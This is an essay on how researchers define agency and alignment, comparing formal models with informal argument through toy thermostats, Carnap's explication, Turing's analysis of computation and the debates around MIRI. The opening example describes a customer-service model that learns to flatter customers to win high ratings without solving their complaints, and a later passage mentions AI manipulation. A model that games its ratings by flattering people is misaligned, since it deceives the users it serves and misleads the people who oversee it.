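# Formal and informal methods for defining agency and alignment problems

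## Formal and informal methods, and what a definition has to do

In the loosest sense, an agent is something that acts to achieve goals, and much AI safety research concerns systems that might fit that description. An alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to act as its designers, its users or humanity intend or should want. For example, a company has an alignment problem if it trains a customer-service model to earn high ratings and the model learns to flatter customers without solving their complaints.

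"Agent" and "aligned" are imprecise words, which researchers make more precise in two ways. With informal methods, they work in ordinary language, using distinctions, examples, counterexamples and arguments. With formal methods, they state the question in terms of defined mathematical objects and rules, so that a person or a computer can work out the consequences. Most research on agency mixes the two, and researchers disagree about which should come first.

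### Is a thermostat an agent?

Philosophers have argued over this question for decades, and it is small enough to answer both formally and informally. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes the informal approach, starting from four conditions drawn largely from earlier work in cognitive science. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it senses in pursuit of that goal. The paper then uses examples to clarify the conditions. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall's movement comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flapping its wings is the source of the flapping.

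A working thermostat seems to meet all four conditions, since it is a distinct box, throws its own switch, has a set temperature, and heats when the room is cold. But an observer can also credit a broken thermostat, whose output never varies from 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. If such descriptions count, the third condition excludes nothing. If they don't, the definition needs a criterion for what makes a goal meaningful, which the four conditions don't provide.

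Writers who start from other conditions for agency reach different verdicts. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) treats the thermostat as the classic simple agent, because it has a sensor, a switch and a minimal model of the world (turning the switch on warms the room). *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that a thermostat is not an agent, because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) defends a narrower conception, on which agents deliberate using a model. These writers agree about how a thermostat works but differ over what the word "agent" is for.

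The formal version uses a toy model invented for illustration. A room is cold, comfortable or hot. At each step a device either heats, which moves the room up one level, or stays off, which moves it down one level (a hot room stays hot under heating, and a cold room stays cold without it). The thermostat heats when the room is cold and otherwise stays off. A device scores one point for every step at which the room is comfortable. In this model, a device is defined as an agent, relative to a scoring rule, if no other device would have a higher long-run average score from any starting temperature.

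A comfortable room stops being comfortable at the next step whatever the device does, so no device can score on more than half the steps. The thermostat scores on half of them, because the room alternates between cold and comfortable, so it is an agent. A broken thermostat that always heats makes the room hot and keeps it hot, so its average score is zero and it is not an agent. There are eight possible devices that respond only to the current temperature, because each has two possible actions at each of three temperatures. The only other agent among them is the device that heats a cold or comfortable room and lets a hot room cool.

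But if the scoring rule instead gives one point for every hot step, the broken thermostat becomes an ideal agent and the working one scores nothing. If every state scores zero, all eight devices pass. This last case is a classic problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a system's goals from its behaviour, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

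So the model gives an exact answer, but that answer depends on a scoring rule that somebody had to pick. Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without mathematics. They argue that every attribution of agency depends on a "reference frame", meaning prior choices about a system's boundary, the causes of its actions, and what counts as a goal or as adapting. They call these choices arbitrary, which is stronger than their argument supports. They also suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain a system's behaviour, and by that standard some would be better than others.

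### The ground between

A lot of work falls between plain prose and mathematics. For example, a diagram can show a feedback loop without any numbers, using arrows from room temperature to sensor, sensor to switch, switch to heater, and heater back to room temperature. A numbered argument that states every premise is another example.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes this middle ground in *Formalization in Philosophy* (2000). He divides formalisation into two steps, the first from ordinary language to a tidied-up technical language and the second from there to symbols. His example is "Roberta is permitted to enter the building". In everyday speech this suggests that she may also stay out. Philosophers drop that suggestion, so that an action can be both permitted and obligatory, and they apply the word to a state of affairs, as in "it is permitted that Roberta enters". They then write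 this as Pq, where P stands for permission and q for Roberta's entering. Hansson observes that most of the philosophically important change happens in the first step, so a paper with no equations may have simplified its subject as drastically as a paper full of them.

### Explication

The standard account of how to replace a loose concept with a tighter one comes from the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap, who called the procedure explication. The inexact concept is the explicandum, and the more exact concept proposed to replace it is the explicatum. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, divide the process into three steps. The first is to clarify the explicandum informally. For "agent", this would mean setting aside estate agents and cleaning agents, and listing some clear cases and clear non-cases.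 The second step is to construct the explicatum, and the third is to apply it in the situations where the old concept was used.

Because the explicandum is inexact, nobody can show that an explicatum captures it correctly. Carnap gave four criteria for judging how good an explicatum is, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes the difficulties with each.

- Similarity: the new concept should resemble the old one. Commentators dispute whether this means covering mostly the same things or preserving the relations within a family of concepts.
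- Exactness: Carnap was sympathetic to the philosopher Arne Naess's idea that one expression is more precise than another if it permits only some of the other's readings and adds none.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept should figure in many general statements, whether empirical laws or theorems. Counting them is hard, since trivial variants of any law multiply without end.
- Simplicity: this matters least and gives way to the other criteria.

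Nothing here requires mathematics. Brun (2016) notes that Carnap did not regard formal methods as a general feature of explication.

Similarity and fruitfulness are also in tension, as Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue. Nobody would learn anything from a definition that reproduced every existing use of a word, so a fruitful definition must depart from existing use somewhere. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that giving a scientific concept to someone puzzled by an everyday one doesn't solve the puzzle and is only a way "to change the subject".

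One way to guard against changing the subject is to say in advance what any acceptable definition must do. The logician Alfred Tarski did this in the 1930s. Before defining truth for formal languages, he set a condition of material adequacy, which required the definition to imply every sentence of the pattern "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". He then built a definition and showed that it met the condition. He distinguished material adequacy from formal correctness, which concerns whether the theory is exact on its own terms.

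W. V. Quine, another logician, later used the ordered pair as his model of explication. The only property mathematicians need from ordered pairs is that (x, y) equals (z, w) only when x = z and y = w. Defining (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}} satisfies that requirement, so the definition is adequate, even if it bears little resemblance to anyone's mental picture of a pair. If an adequate definition of agency must not count every device as an agent, the toy definition fails when it allows the all-zero scoring rule, because every device then counts as one.

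### The case of "planet"

The word "planet" has gone through several explications, which *How do you define a planet?* (Howells, 2026) recounts. Greek astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. After Copernicus, a planet was a body that orbits the Sun. Ceres, discovered in 1801, counted as a planet until astronomers found dozens of similar bodies nearby and reclassified them all as asteroids. Pluto lost its status as a planet after astronomers found that the region beyond Neptune was just as crowded and, in 2005, a team discovered Eris, which is more massive than Pluto.

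Members of the International Astronomical Union then voted to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit (IAU, 2006). Eight of the nine familiar planets kept their status, so similarity is high.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a largely unproblematic explication, but astronomers have been less satisfied with it. In *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024) object that the definition excludes planets around other stars and doesn't specify how large a zone a planet must clear, or how thoroughly. One NASA scientist told National Geographic that "not even Earth or Jupiter have cleared their orbits", since asteroids travel near both (*Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago*, 2026).

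Margot and colleagues in effect treat the 2006 definition as a fresh explicandum. They calculate the smallest mass a body would need to clear its zone within a fixed time, and divide the body's actual mass by it. For the Solar System, allowing ten billion years, the ratio is

Π = 807 m / a^(9/8),

where m is the body's mass in Earth masses and a is its average distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. The Earth scores 807. Pluto, with about 0.0022 Earth masses at a distance of 39.5, scores roughly 0.03. All eight planets lie above 1, and a gap of three orders of magnitude separates them from the other bodies in the sample that orbit the Sun. The formula measures the ability to clear a zone, so a few stray asteroids no longer threaten the Earth's status.

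They add a requirement to Carnap's list, that a definition should rest on things people can measure. Astronomers can usually estimate the mass and orbit of a distant planet but cannot determine its shape, so roundness is a poor test. Anyone who defines agency by a system's inner beliefs or goals must likewise decide what to measure. A better formula has not ended the dispute over what counts as a planet. UCLA SETI's *IAU Response to Proposed Planet Definition Resolution* records that an IAU division wanted wider discussion of the proposal in 2024 before any full vote.

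### What formalisation gains and what it risks

Hansson lists four benefits of formalisation in philosophy. It encourages economy by leading philosophers to ask which concepts can be defined in terms of others. Philosophers had defined "good" both as "better than its negation" and as "better than something indifferent", and it took formal work to show that the two definitions are not generally equivalent. Formalisation also exposes hidden assumptions. When people discuss preferences informally, they take some set of alternatives for granted, but a formal model has to specify that set. The third benefit is that it supports reasoning too delicate for ordinary language, such as Tarski's work on truth. Finally, it encourages completeness, as when logicians search for a full list of valid rules of inference and find problems nobody had noticed.

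His list of dangers is longer.

| Danger | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Oversimplifying | Logics of value tend to leave out "acceptable" and "fairly good" |
| Merging distinct concepts | A single symbol for obligation covers both "must" and "ought" |
| Mistaking a convenient starting point for a basic concept | Logicians start from "at least as good as", though "better" and "equal in value" are the more natural pair |
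| Adding devices with no sensible meaning | Some logicians call a thing good if it is better than a tautology |
| Studying artefacts of the model | In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, one moral dilemma makes everything obligatory |
| Smuggling in claims about what exists | Predicate logic presupposes individual objects, which suits Plato's metaphysics badly |
| Writing cryptically | Authors introduce symbols and leave readers to interpret them |

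No device can keep the toy room comfortable for more than half the time, but this limit is also an artefact. A heating engineer learns nothing from it, because it follows from a model in which the temperature can never stay at "comfortable". In *Formal Methods in Philosophy*, Dutilh Novaes uses the term "system imprisonment" for the general risk that a researcher mistakes a feature of the formal system for a discovery about its subject. The safeguard is a bridging premise, a claim that the model's assumptions and quantities match the real systems that the conclusion is about. That claim needs a separate defence, since the proof cannot establish it.

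Formal work can still produce surprising results. Dutilh Novaes cites the philosopher David Lewis's 1976 proof against the attractive idea that the probability of "if A, then B" is the probability of B given A. A model can also remain useful despite a counterexample. Hansson advises that if fixing a model would make it much more complicated, one should keep using it and remember its weaknesses. He judges a formalisation by how many of the questions it raises matter outside the formalism, compared with how many exist only inside it.

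### Policies, utilities and decision processes

Formal work on agency uses a few mathematical objects. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives an agent's action for each history of observations. For example, "Heat if the last reading was cold, otherwise stay off" is a policy. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability: EU = Σ p(o) × u(o). Suppose a householder gives a comfortable evening a utility of 10, a chilly one 6 and a freezing one 0. A new boiler works with probability 0.7, making the evening comfortable, and breaks down with probability 0.3, leaving the house freezing. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The old boiler guarantees a chilly evening, worth 6, so a householder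 who maximises expected utility buys the new one. If the new boiler's chance of working were below 0.6, the householder would keep the old one.

A Markov decision process extends this to a series of choices. It consists of

- a set of states, s;
- a set of actions, a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.

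"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The toy room is a Markov decision process with three states, two actions, deterministic transitions and a reward of 1 for each comfortable step. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected reward over time. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, though the toy room uses a long-run average.

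Writing down these four parts requires first deciding, informally, where the agent ends and its environment begins. The heater could belong to either. Abel and colleagues cite a result by the computer scientist Nan Jiang showing that even the optimal policy can depend on this boundary.

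## Whether to model first or argue first

Even in the toy room, drawing the device's boundary took some argument before the mathematics could start. But the worst flaw in the toy definition, that every device passes when every state scores zero, only becomes obvious once someone has written the definition down. Some people who want to define agency conclude from this that they should argue until the concept is clear before building a model, while others conclude that they should build a model almost at once and learn from what it gets wrong.

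### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser made the case for arguing first in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety non-profit he ran at the time. He expected the research to begin with vague wishes, such as that an AI should stay beneficial while it rewrites its own code. Researchers would then turn parts of these wishes into mathematical problems, and engineers would build software from the solutions.

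One argument for modeling first cites the study of causation as a precedent. Philosophers had argued for centuries about whether anyone could learn what causes what, and some held that it always takes an experiment. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers wrote programs that find them in seconds.

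An invented example shows how this is possible. A lamp lights when at least one of two fair coins shows heads. Someone who doesn't know how the coins and the lamp are connected records the state of all three thousands of times. Overall, the coins are unrelated. But when the lamp is on, the first coin shows heads every time the second shows tails, and only half the time when the second shows heads. If the first coin controlled the lamp and the lamp controlled the second coin, or if the lamp controlled both coins, the coins would normally be related overall. The records fit an arrangement in which each coin affects the lamp.

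The word "normally" contains an unstated assumption. Suppose the lamp lights when the coins match and stays off otherwise. Then knowing one of the three doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third, so the records look the same whichever of the three is the effect. The inference about causes works only if there are no such coincidences. Researchers call this assumption faithfulness, and now that it is defined, they can ask whether it holds for their data.

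The history does not divide neatly into three stages. Around 1920, the geneticist Sewall Wright was drawing causal diagrams with numbers on the arrows, while philosophers were still far from agreeing on what a cause is. By the 1950s, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach was using probability theory to explain causation. When Pearl began working on the problem, people had been combining argument and mathematics for about seventy years.

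Muehlhauser also admits in MIRI's essay that people are much better at turning mathematics into engineering than at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. His example is Solomonoff induction, a formal rule that predicts data by considering every program that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. (It is also part of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent.) Some sophisticated thinkers had claimed that this rule solves the problem of induction. Muehlhauser thinks it falls short for subtle reasons, and that a similar mistake could be fatal in designing a self-improving AI.

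adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, doubted that this order suited AI safety. The necessary formalisation might be impossible, and even if it were possible there might not be time to finish it. And if advanced AI came from neural networks, researchers would need to align neural networks, which is a different job from writing down a perfectly aligned agent from scratch. Neural networks have only become more dominant since he wrote, which strengthens his case.

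Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute, replied in the comments that nobody there had set out to formalise all of philosophy. His colleagues had tried to sketch how to align an AI, immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, and wanted to resolve them. He compared people who are confused about decision theory to people who don't know whether chess is computable and so are badly placed to design a good chess program. He also thought Pearl's real achievement was clearing up confusion about causation, and that "merely formalizing" it would have been worth less. adamShimi answered that even this success was provisional, since Scott Garrabrant, also of the institute, had developed a rival formalism that called some of Pearl's assumptions into question.

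In Bensinger's account, the philosophical puzzles arose because people had tried to write down a design, which doesn't sound much like starting with philosophy.

### Modelling early

People often can't tell what their assumptions imply until they calculate. A good example is the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's work in the 2010s on two attractive rules for rational belief. The first is to believe whatever is probable enough, and the second is to believe the combination of any two things one already believes.

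The rules seem to clash in a lottery. Suppose exactly one of three tickets will win, each ticket has an equal chance, and "probable enough" means at least 0.6. Each ticket has a two-thirds chance of losing, so a person should believe of each that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, so the person should believe that too, which is impossible. A natural reaction is to give up one of the rules.

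Leitgeb showed that both can stand only if the threshold depends on the probabilities. If the tickets' chances of winning are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.6 works. Every claim that reaches it would be true if the first ticket won, so the claims can't contradict one another. But in the fair lottery, the only safe beliefs are certainties. It would be hard to discover this dependence by reflecting on the word "belief".

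Dutilh Novaes and Reck explain the benefit of formal tools psychologically: following mechanical rules stops people from falling back on their usual habits of thought, including the bad ones. Their evidence comes from research on simple prediction formulas, which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954. In a typical study, counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students after interviewing each student for 45 minutes and looking at school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. According to later research they cite, such formulas beat expert judgement in about 60% of comparisons and equal it in the rest. One reason is that experts are less consistent than formulas. Expert radiologists contradicted themselves 20% of the time when they looked at the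 same chest X-ray on different days.

This is good evidence for using formulas to make predictions, but it doesn't transfer easily to definitions. The students received grades, so the competing predictions could be checked against them. We will never have an answer key for "Is this an agent?", so a bad formula for agency could stay in use for a long time. Dutilh Novaes and Reck accept that the prediction formulas are not strictly explications, since their main purpose isn't to form new concepts.

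Physics may be a better precedent, because physicists have redefined their basic concepts by putting them in models. Landsman (2025) argues in *Rigour from rules* that definitions in mathematical physics make concepts such as space and time precise by giving rules for using them in a theory's models. On this view, a physicist doesn't have to settle what time is before writing down a theory of motion. But Newton's theory also gave people a reason to adopt its concepts by predicting the movements of the planets, and no theory of agency has a comparable record of prediction.

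Several AI safety researchers have defended early modelling on more modest grounds. Stuart Armstrong expected formal work to help researchers divide the problem into useful parts, solve some of them in ways that would apply to any AI design, and see clearly what remained unsolved. He also expected it to expose hidden assumptions in informal proposals, so that researchers could discard the naive ones.

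Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, wants to use formal methods while designing a system, before any code exists. He thinks it would be hopeless to apply them afterwards to millions of lines of code written by trial and error. He looks for safety properties that hold whatever learning algorithm a system uses, and compares them to loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program repeats a step. For a program that adds up a list, the invariant might be "the running total equals the sum of the items read so far", which explains the program better than its code does. Holtman lists about a dozen papers as progress, but concedes that others in the field see none.

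### Ad hoc formulas

People who formalize early risk becoming too attached to their formulas. adamShimi insists that the aim of conceptual research is "deconfusion, not formalization", where deconfusion means learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He came to alignment from theoretical computer science, where writing equations felt more like real work than discussion did, and he warns people with similar backgrounds about two traps.

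One trap is to rush out a formula and then study it, forgetting the idea it was supposed to capture. He admits to having done this with a definition of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome. The other trap is to judge a formalisation by a mathematician's standards. Mathematicians admire sophistication, elegance and generality, but he thinks most of the useful formal work in alignment needs little more than graphs, probability and some geometry. He would rather have a messy model that keeps a crucial detail than an elegant one that loses it. And there is no need to prove a result for every topological space if only Euclidean spaces will ever come up.

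He gives philosophers and most social scientists the opposite advice, encouraging them to play with simple models. They already distrust formalisation, so they are more likely to err by avoiding it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth) criticised the goal-directedness formula, then explained in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* what is wrong with definitions of that sort. He imagines an early twentieth-century scientist who wants to measure how much information a noisy reading of an engine's temperature contains about the actual temperature. In this example, the statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient, which has some sensible properties.

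A formal measure can also fail to capture the concept it was meant to define. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X². Anyone who knows X knows Y exactly. But X averages zero, and so does XY, which is X³, so the correlation between X and Y is zero and, by Pearson's measure, X contains no information about Y.

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, instead began with a few requirements for a measure of uncertainty. For example, it should rise with the number of equally likely possibilities, and splitting one choice into two successive choices should leave the total unchanged. He then proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only H = −Σ p log p meets them all. The information that X contains about Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. In the example this is about 0.92 bits, which is all of the uncertainty about Y.

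Wentworth wants intuitive arguments to determine a definition the way a set of equations determines its solution. If the arguments allow many different formulas, there is little reason to think the chosen one matches the concept. Definitions can meet this standard without being rigorous. Newton and Leibniz had no rigorous foundation for calculus, but it wasn't ad hoc in Wentworth's sense, because its formulas matched the intuitive ideas behind them.

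Wentworth recommends looking for such arguments by formalising a concept for one use at a time. Important constraints are easier to notice in a particular setting, and the researcher can then see what form they take in another. He compares this to locating a point on a map by triangulation, and rarely expects to succeed with fewer than three uses. The uses should feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he discusses agency in both *E. coli*, a bacterium that finds its way to sugar, and financial markets. A definition designed only for the bacterium might require an agent to have a body. A market has no body, so a definition that covers both must drop that requirement or replace it with something more abstract.

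Triangulating a definition of "agent" from its different uses is weakest where it relies on the hunch that they all involve one phenomenon. People long treated jade as a single stone, but it is two different minerals, so no amount of triangulation would have produced one chemical formula for it. "Agent" might also cover more than one phenomenon, and repeated failures to unify its uses would be at least some evidence of that.

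One reader of the warnings about premature formalisation thought they understated the value of mathematics. The reader argued that a completely clarified concept will have a natural formalisation almost by definition, and that researchers find out whether they understand a concept as well as they think by trying to formalise it, much as they would by trying to write a computer program that has the property in question. Productive research would then generate many formalisms that look premature. The writer who gave the warnings accepted nearly all of this, but held that researchers can often stop earlier because many practical purposes don't need a complete formalisation.

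The phrase "almost by definition" makes the reader's claim hard to test, because whenever a concept is hard to formalise, one can say that nobody has fully clarified it yet. The advice to attempt a formalisation as a check is sound whether or not the claim is true, and following it takes little effort if people are willing to throw the result away.

### Going back and forth

Dutilh Novaes and Reck point out that Carnap's procedure can be repeated, with the explicatum of one explication becoming the explicandum of the next. They illustrate this with the history of deduction. Members of Plato's Academy practised debate. Aristotle turned the practice into a regulated game of questions and answers, then defined a deductive argument as one in which the conclusion follows necessarily from what the speaker has laid down. He later built a system of valid argument forms, which modern logicians have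 rewritten in their own notation.

Every step made the concept more exact but also narrower. Aristotle's definition excluded the arguments by analogy and from examples that debaters in the Academy had used. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises, in sentences such as "All A are B" and "Some A are not B".

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, described a faster version of this cycle in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue set in a classroom. The class discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The formula holds for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student brings up a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

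Lakatos prefers to go back to the proof and find the step that fails, rather than simply declare that these objects aren't real polyhedra, which he calls "monster-barring". The proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, which is possible for a cube but not for a picture frame. The class can therefore restrict the theorem to solids that can be flattened this way. This better definition came out of a faulty proof, and it would have been hard to think of before anyone had attempted a proof.

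Simply banning the all-zero scoring rule from the toy definition of agency is monster-barring, because it excludes a counterexample without explaining what is wrong with it. An explanation would be better, and it might rule out other scoring rules as well.

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, agrees with Hansson that a good model can survive counterexamples. He argues that philosophers, like scientists, often make progress by building better models. Philosophers also sometimes misjudge cases, so a method that lets a single case refute a theory is fragile.

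These views are easier to combine than they look. In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's description of how philosophers normally work, one person proposes a theory, such as that knowledge is justified true belief, and another tests it on an odd case, such as someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock by luck. If the theory and the intuition about the case disagree, philosophers may give up either one, since the theory's simplicity carries weight as well as the intuition. A mathematical model can replace the proposed theory without changing the rest of the procedure.

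### Does a model change the subject?

Strawson's complaint about explication applies to anyone who replaces an everyday concept with a technical one, whether they model or argue first. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) shows that his argument goes deeper than the slogan about changing the subject. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there is no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so it seems to follow that the plate is neither and has no property of that kind. This conclusion looks absurd even though each step towards it looks reasonable.

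A physicist can remove the puzzle by talking only about temperature. The plate has one temperature, a thermometer will measure it, and Jessica or Luke may be mistaken about it. But this doesn't explain why the original argument was tempting, which is what the puzzled person wanted to know. Strawson allowed that a concept much closer to the everyday one could help, but he thought most of the insight would come from explaining in ordinary language how the two concepts were related.

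Carnap replied to Strawson by comparing everyday language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes, and a technical concept to a microtome, an instrument that cuts very thin slices for a microscope. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, thinks this misses the point, because the bacteriologist had no question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher is asking about the everyday concept.

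The distinction is useful for agency too. An engineer who wants to predict what a chatbot will do can, like the bacteriologist, use any concept that predicts well. Someone who wonders whether the chatbot really wants anything is asking the same kind of question as the one about the pocketknife.

Maher illustrates his own answer to Strawson with a claim about evidence. The philosopher Jean Nicod held that observing a black crow makes it more probable that all crows are black. Anyone who tries to state this precisely soon notices that it depends on what else one knows. The statistician I. J. Good gave an example in 1967. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. One has a hundred crows, all black, and the other has a thousand black crows and one white one. Each also has a million other birds. A randomly chosen bird is about ten times as likely to be a black crow in the second world, so seeing a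 black crow is evidence that *not* all crows are black.

Nicod's claim therefore needs a clause such as "given no background evidence". Maher defined a precise mathematical counterpart of "makes more probable" and proved that the amended claim is false for this counterpart. The proof alone doesn't show anything about the ordinary concept. But he had already argued that the counterpart and the ordinary concept agree in other cases, which is some reason to expect them to agree here. He also translated the proof back into ordinary language and found that it still made sense.

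Pinder observes that this method works only for people who keep using the old concept alongside the new one. Someone who has completely replaced "warm" with "temperature" no longer has the old concept to translate the results back into. Of the replies to Strawson, this one has the clearest practical lesson, which is to keep using both concepts until the comparison is finished.

Experiments can help with the comparison. Pinder describes one by the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who wanted to test a formula for how well a hypothesis h explains some evidence e:

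ℰ(e, h) = (P(h | e) − P(h | ¬e)) / (P(h | e) + P(h | ¬e)).

If h has a probability of 0.8 given the evidence and 0.2 given its absence, the score is 0.6. Schupbach showed people two urns with different mixtures of black and white balls, then drew balls from one without saying which. After each draw, he asked how well "the balls come from urn A" and "the balls come from urn B" explained the results. His formula matched their judgements better, on average, than the rival formulas did. This is initial evidence, from one artificial task, that the formula resembles the everyday concept.

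A close resemblance between a formalisation and its subject brings back the tension between similarity and fruitfulness, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck call the paradox of adequate formalisation. They argue that the more a formalisation reveals about its subject, the worse the match must be. One of their referees suggested that this is just a trade-off between two virtues, but they insist it is more serious. They seem to assume that people already know everything that follows from their own concepts. If people don't, a definition could match a concept almost perfectly and still surprise everyone who uses it, as one did in 1936.

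### How Turing defined computation

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given formula of basic logic is valid. Someone could show that such a procedure exists by producing one, but proving that none exists requires a definition of "mechanical procedure", because the proof must rule out all of them.

Alonzo Church at Princeton soon proposed a definition based on the lambda calculus, his notation for functions, and the logician Kurt Gödel described another based on systems of equations. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions pick out the same functions. Church took this as evidence that the definitions captured the informal idea. Gödel, who had called Church's original proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", was still unconvinced.

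He had reason to be careful, because definitions can agree with one another and still leave something out. The primitive recursive functions can be defined by equations or, roughly, as the functions a program can compute if it must fix the number of repetitions of every loop before the loop starts. These two definitions are provably equivalent. Yet both exclude a function that Ackermann had published in 1928, which anyone can calculate by following simple rules but which grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

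In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Alan Turing started instead by asking what a person calculating with pencil and paper can possibly do.

- The person writes symbols in the squares of an exercise book, and a single long strip of squares would serve as well.
- There are only finitely many different symbols, because in an infinite collection some would be too alike to tell apart.
- The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
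- For similar reasons, only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation.
- At each step the person's state of mind and the symbols in view determine what happens next. The person may change a symbol, look at a nearby square and enter a new state of mind.

A simple machine with a tape and a finite table of instructions can imitate a person doing a calculation. Turing also offered a version for readers who objected to talk of states of mind. The person could stop after any step and leave a note explaining how to continue, and the note would replace the state of mind.

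Turing argued that these machines can carry out any routine calculation, then proved that none of them can solve Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. Church had reached the same negative answer slightly earlier with his own definition, but in a review of Turing's paper he conceded that Turing's definition had the advantage of matching the ordinary notion in an immediately evident way. Gödel also came to credit Turing with the convincing analysis.

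Turing gave a reason to think that no calculable function had been left out, which the equivalence proofs had not done. Church and Gödel had each described a class of functions, and a sceptic could always wonder whether some calculable function lay outside it. Turing argued from the limits of the person doing the calculating, so a sceptic would have to say which of those limits a person could exceed. He had therefore defended the bridging premise separately from the theorem. He knew this defence was not a proof, and wrote that all such arguments are bound to be appeals to intuition. When his definition also turned out to be equivalent to Church's and Gödel's, the agreement counted for more because one of the definitions now had an independent argument behind it.

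Turing's definition of computability is the best historical case for arguing first, though it built on earlier formal work. The decision problem came from formal logic, and Ackermann's function had already shown that a plausible definition could be too narrow. The case also weakens the paradox of adequate formalisation, because Turing's definition fits the old idea of routine calculation unusually well, and he used it to prove that a procedure many people had hoped for cannot exist.

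It's unclear whether anyone can define agency as successfully as Turing defined routine calculation. Turing needed to cover only people following fixed rules, so his definition survives even if, as Gödel later objected, the human mind as a whole might keep developing new states without limit. Mathematicians in 1936 already agreed about almost every clear case of routine calculation, but people who write about agency still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent.

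### Choosing where to start

Argument should come first when the goal is to prove that something is impossible. Such a proof is only as convincing as the argument that its definitions cover every case. A theorem that no agent can meet some safety requirement would need an argument of this kind, as Turing's proof did. Argument should also come first when people are using one word for several things, since building a model would mean choosing one of those meanings without making the choice explicit.

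Starting with a model makes more sense when its predictions will be checked against outcomes, as the counsellors' and the formulas' predictions were checked against students' actual grades, or when several assumptions interact in ways that nobody can work out unaided, as in the lottery. It also helps if the model takes little effort to build. The toy room took a few sentences to set up, so nobody has much reason to defend it.

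Wentworth's approach suits words such as "agent" that have several established uses and no agreed core. Once researchers have a decent model and a counterexample to it, Lakatos's method of going back to the step that failed is likely to be more productive than starting again.

Researchers also disagree about how exact a definition has to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Muehlhauser ran, argued that even "paperclip" is too vague to serve as the goal of a very powerful AI, because the AI would seek out borderline objects that it classified differently from people. Carlsmith thinks this standard is too strict. In his view, a concept only needs to withstand the optimization pressure that a particular AI will put on it, and an AI that tries to be honest puts less pressure on "honesty" than one that tries to be as honest as possible. He is more worried about the concept of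 "manipulation", because AI systems may soon be able to influence people in ways they can't understand or evaluate, and he doubts that there is an objectively correct way to extend every human concept to such new cases.

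## How universal intelligence was defined, criticised and revised

Researchers have worked on one formal definition of intelligence for nearly twenty years, alternating between argument and proof. Legg and Hutter (2007) began *Universal Intelligence* by saying that nobody really knows what intelligence is, especially in machines that are very unlike people. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarised what these had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into an equation, piece by piece.

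Before Legg and Hutter defined their measure, Hutter had already described the ideal agent AIXI and a way of ranking agents that puts AIXI at the top. They derived the measure from that ranking. The survey of definitions was therefore more a check on the equation than its source, although the argument appears to come first.

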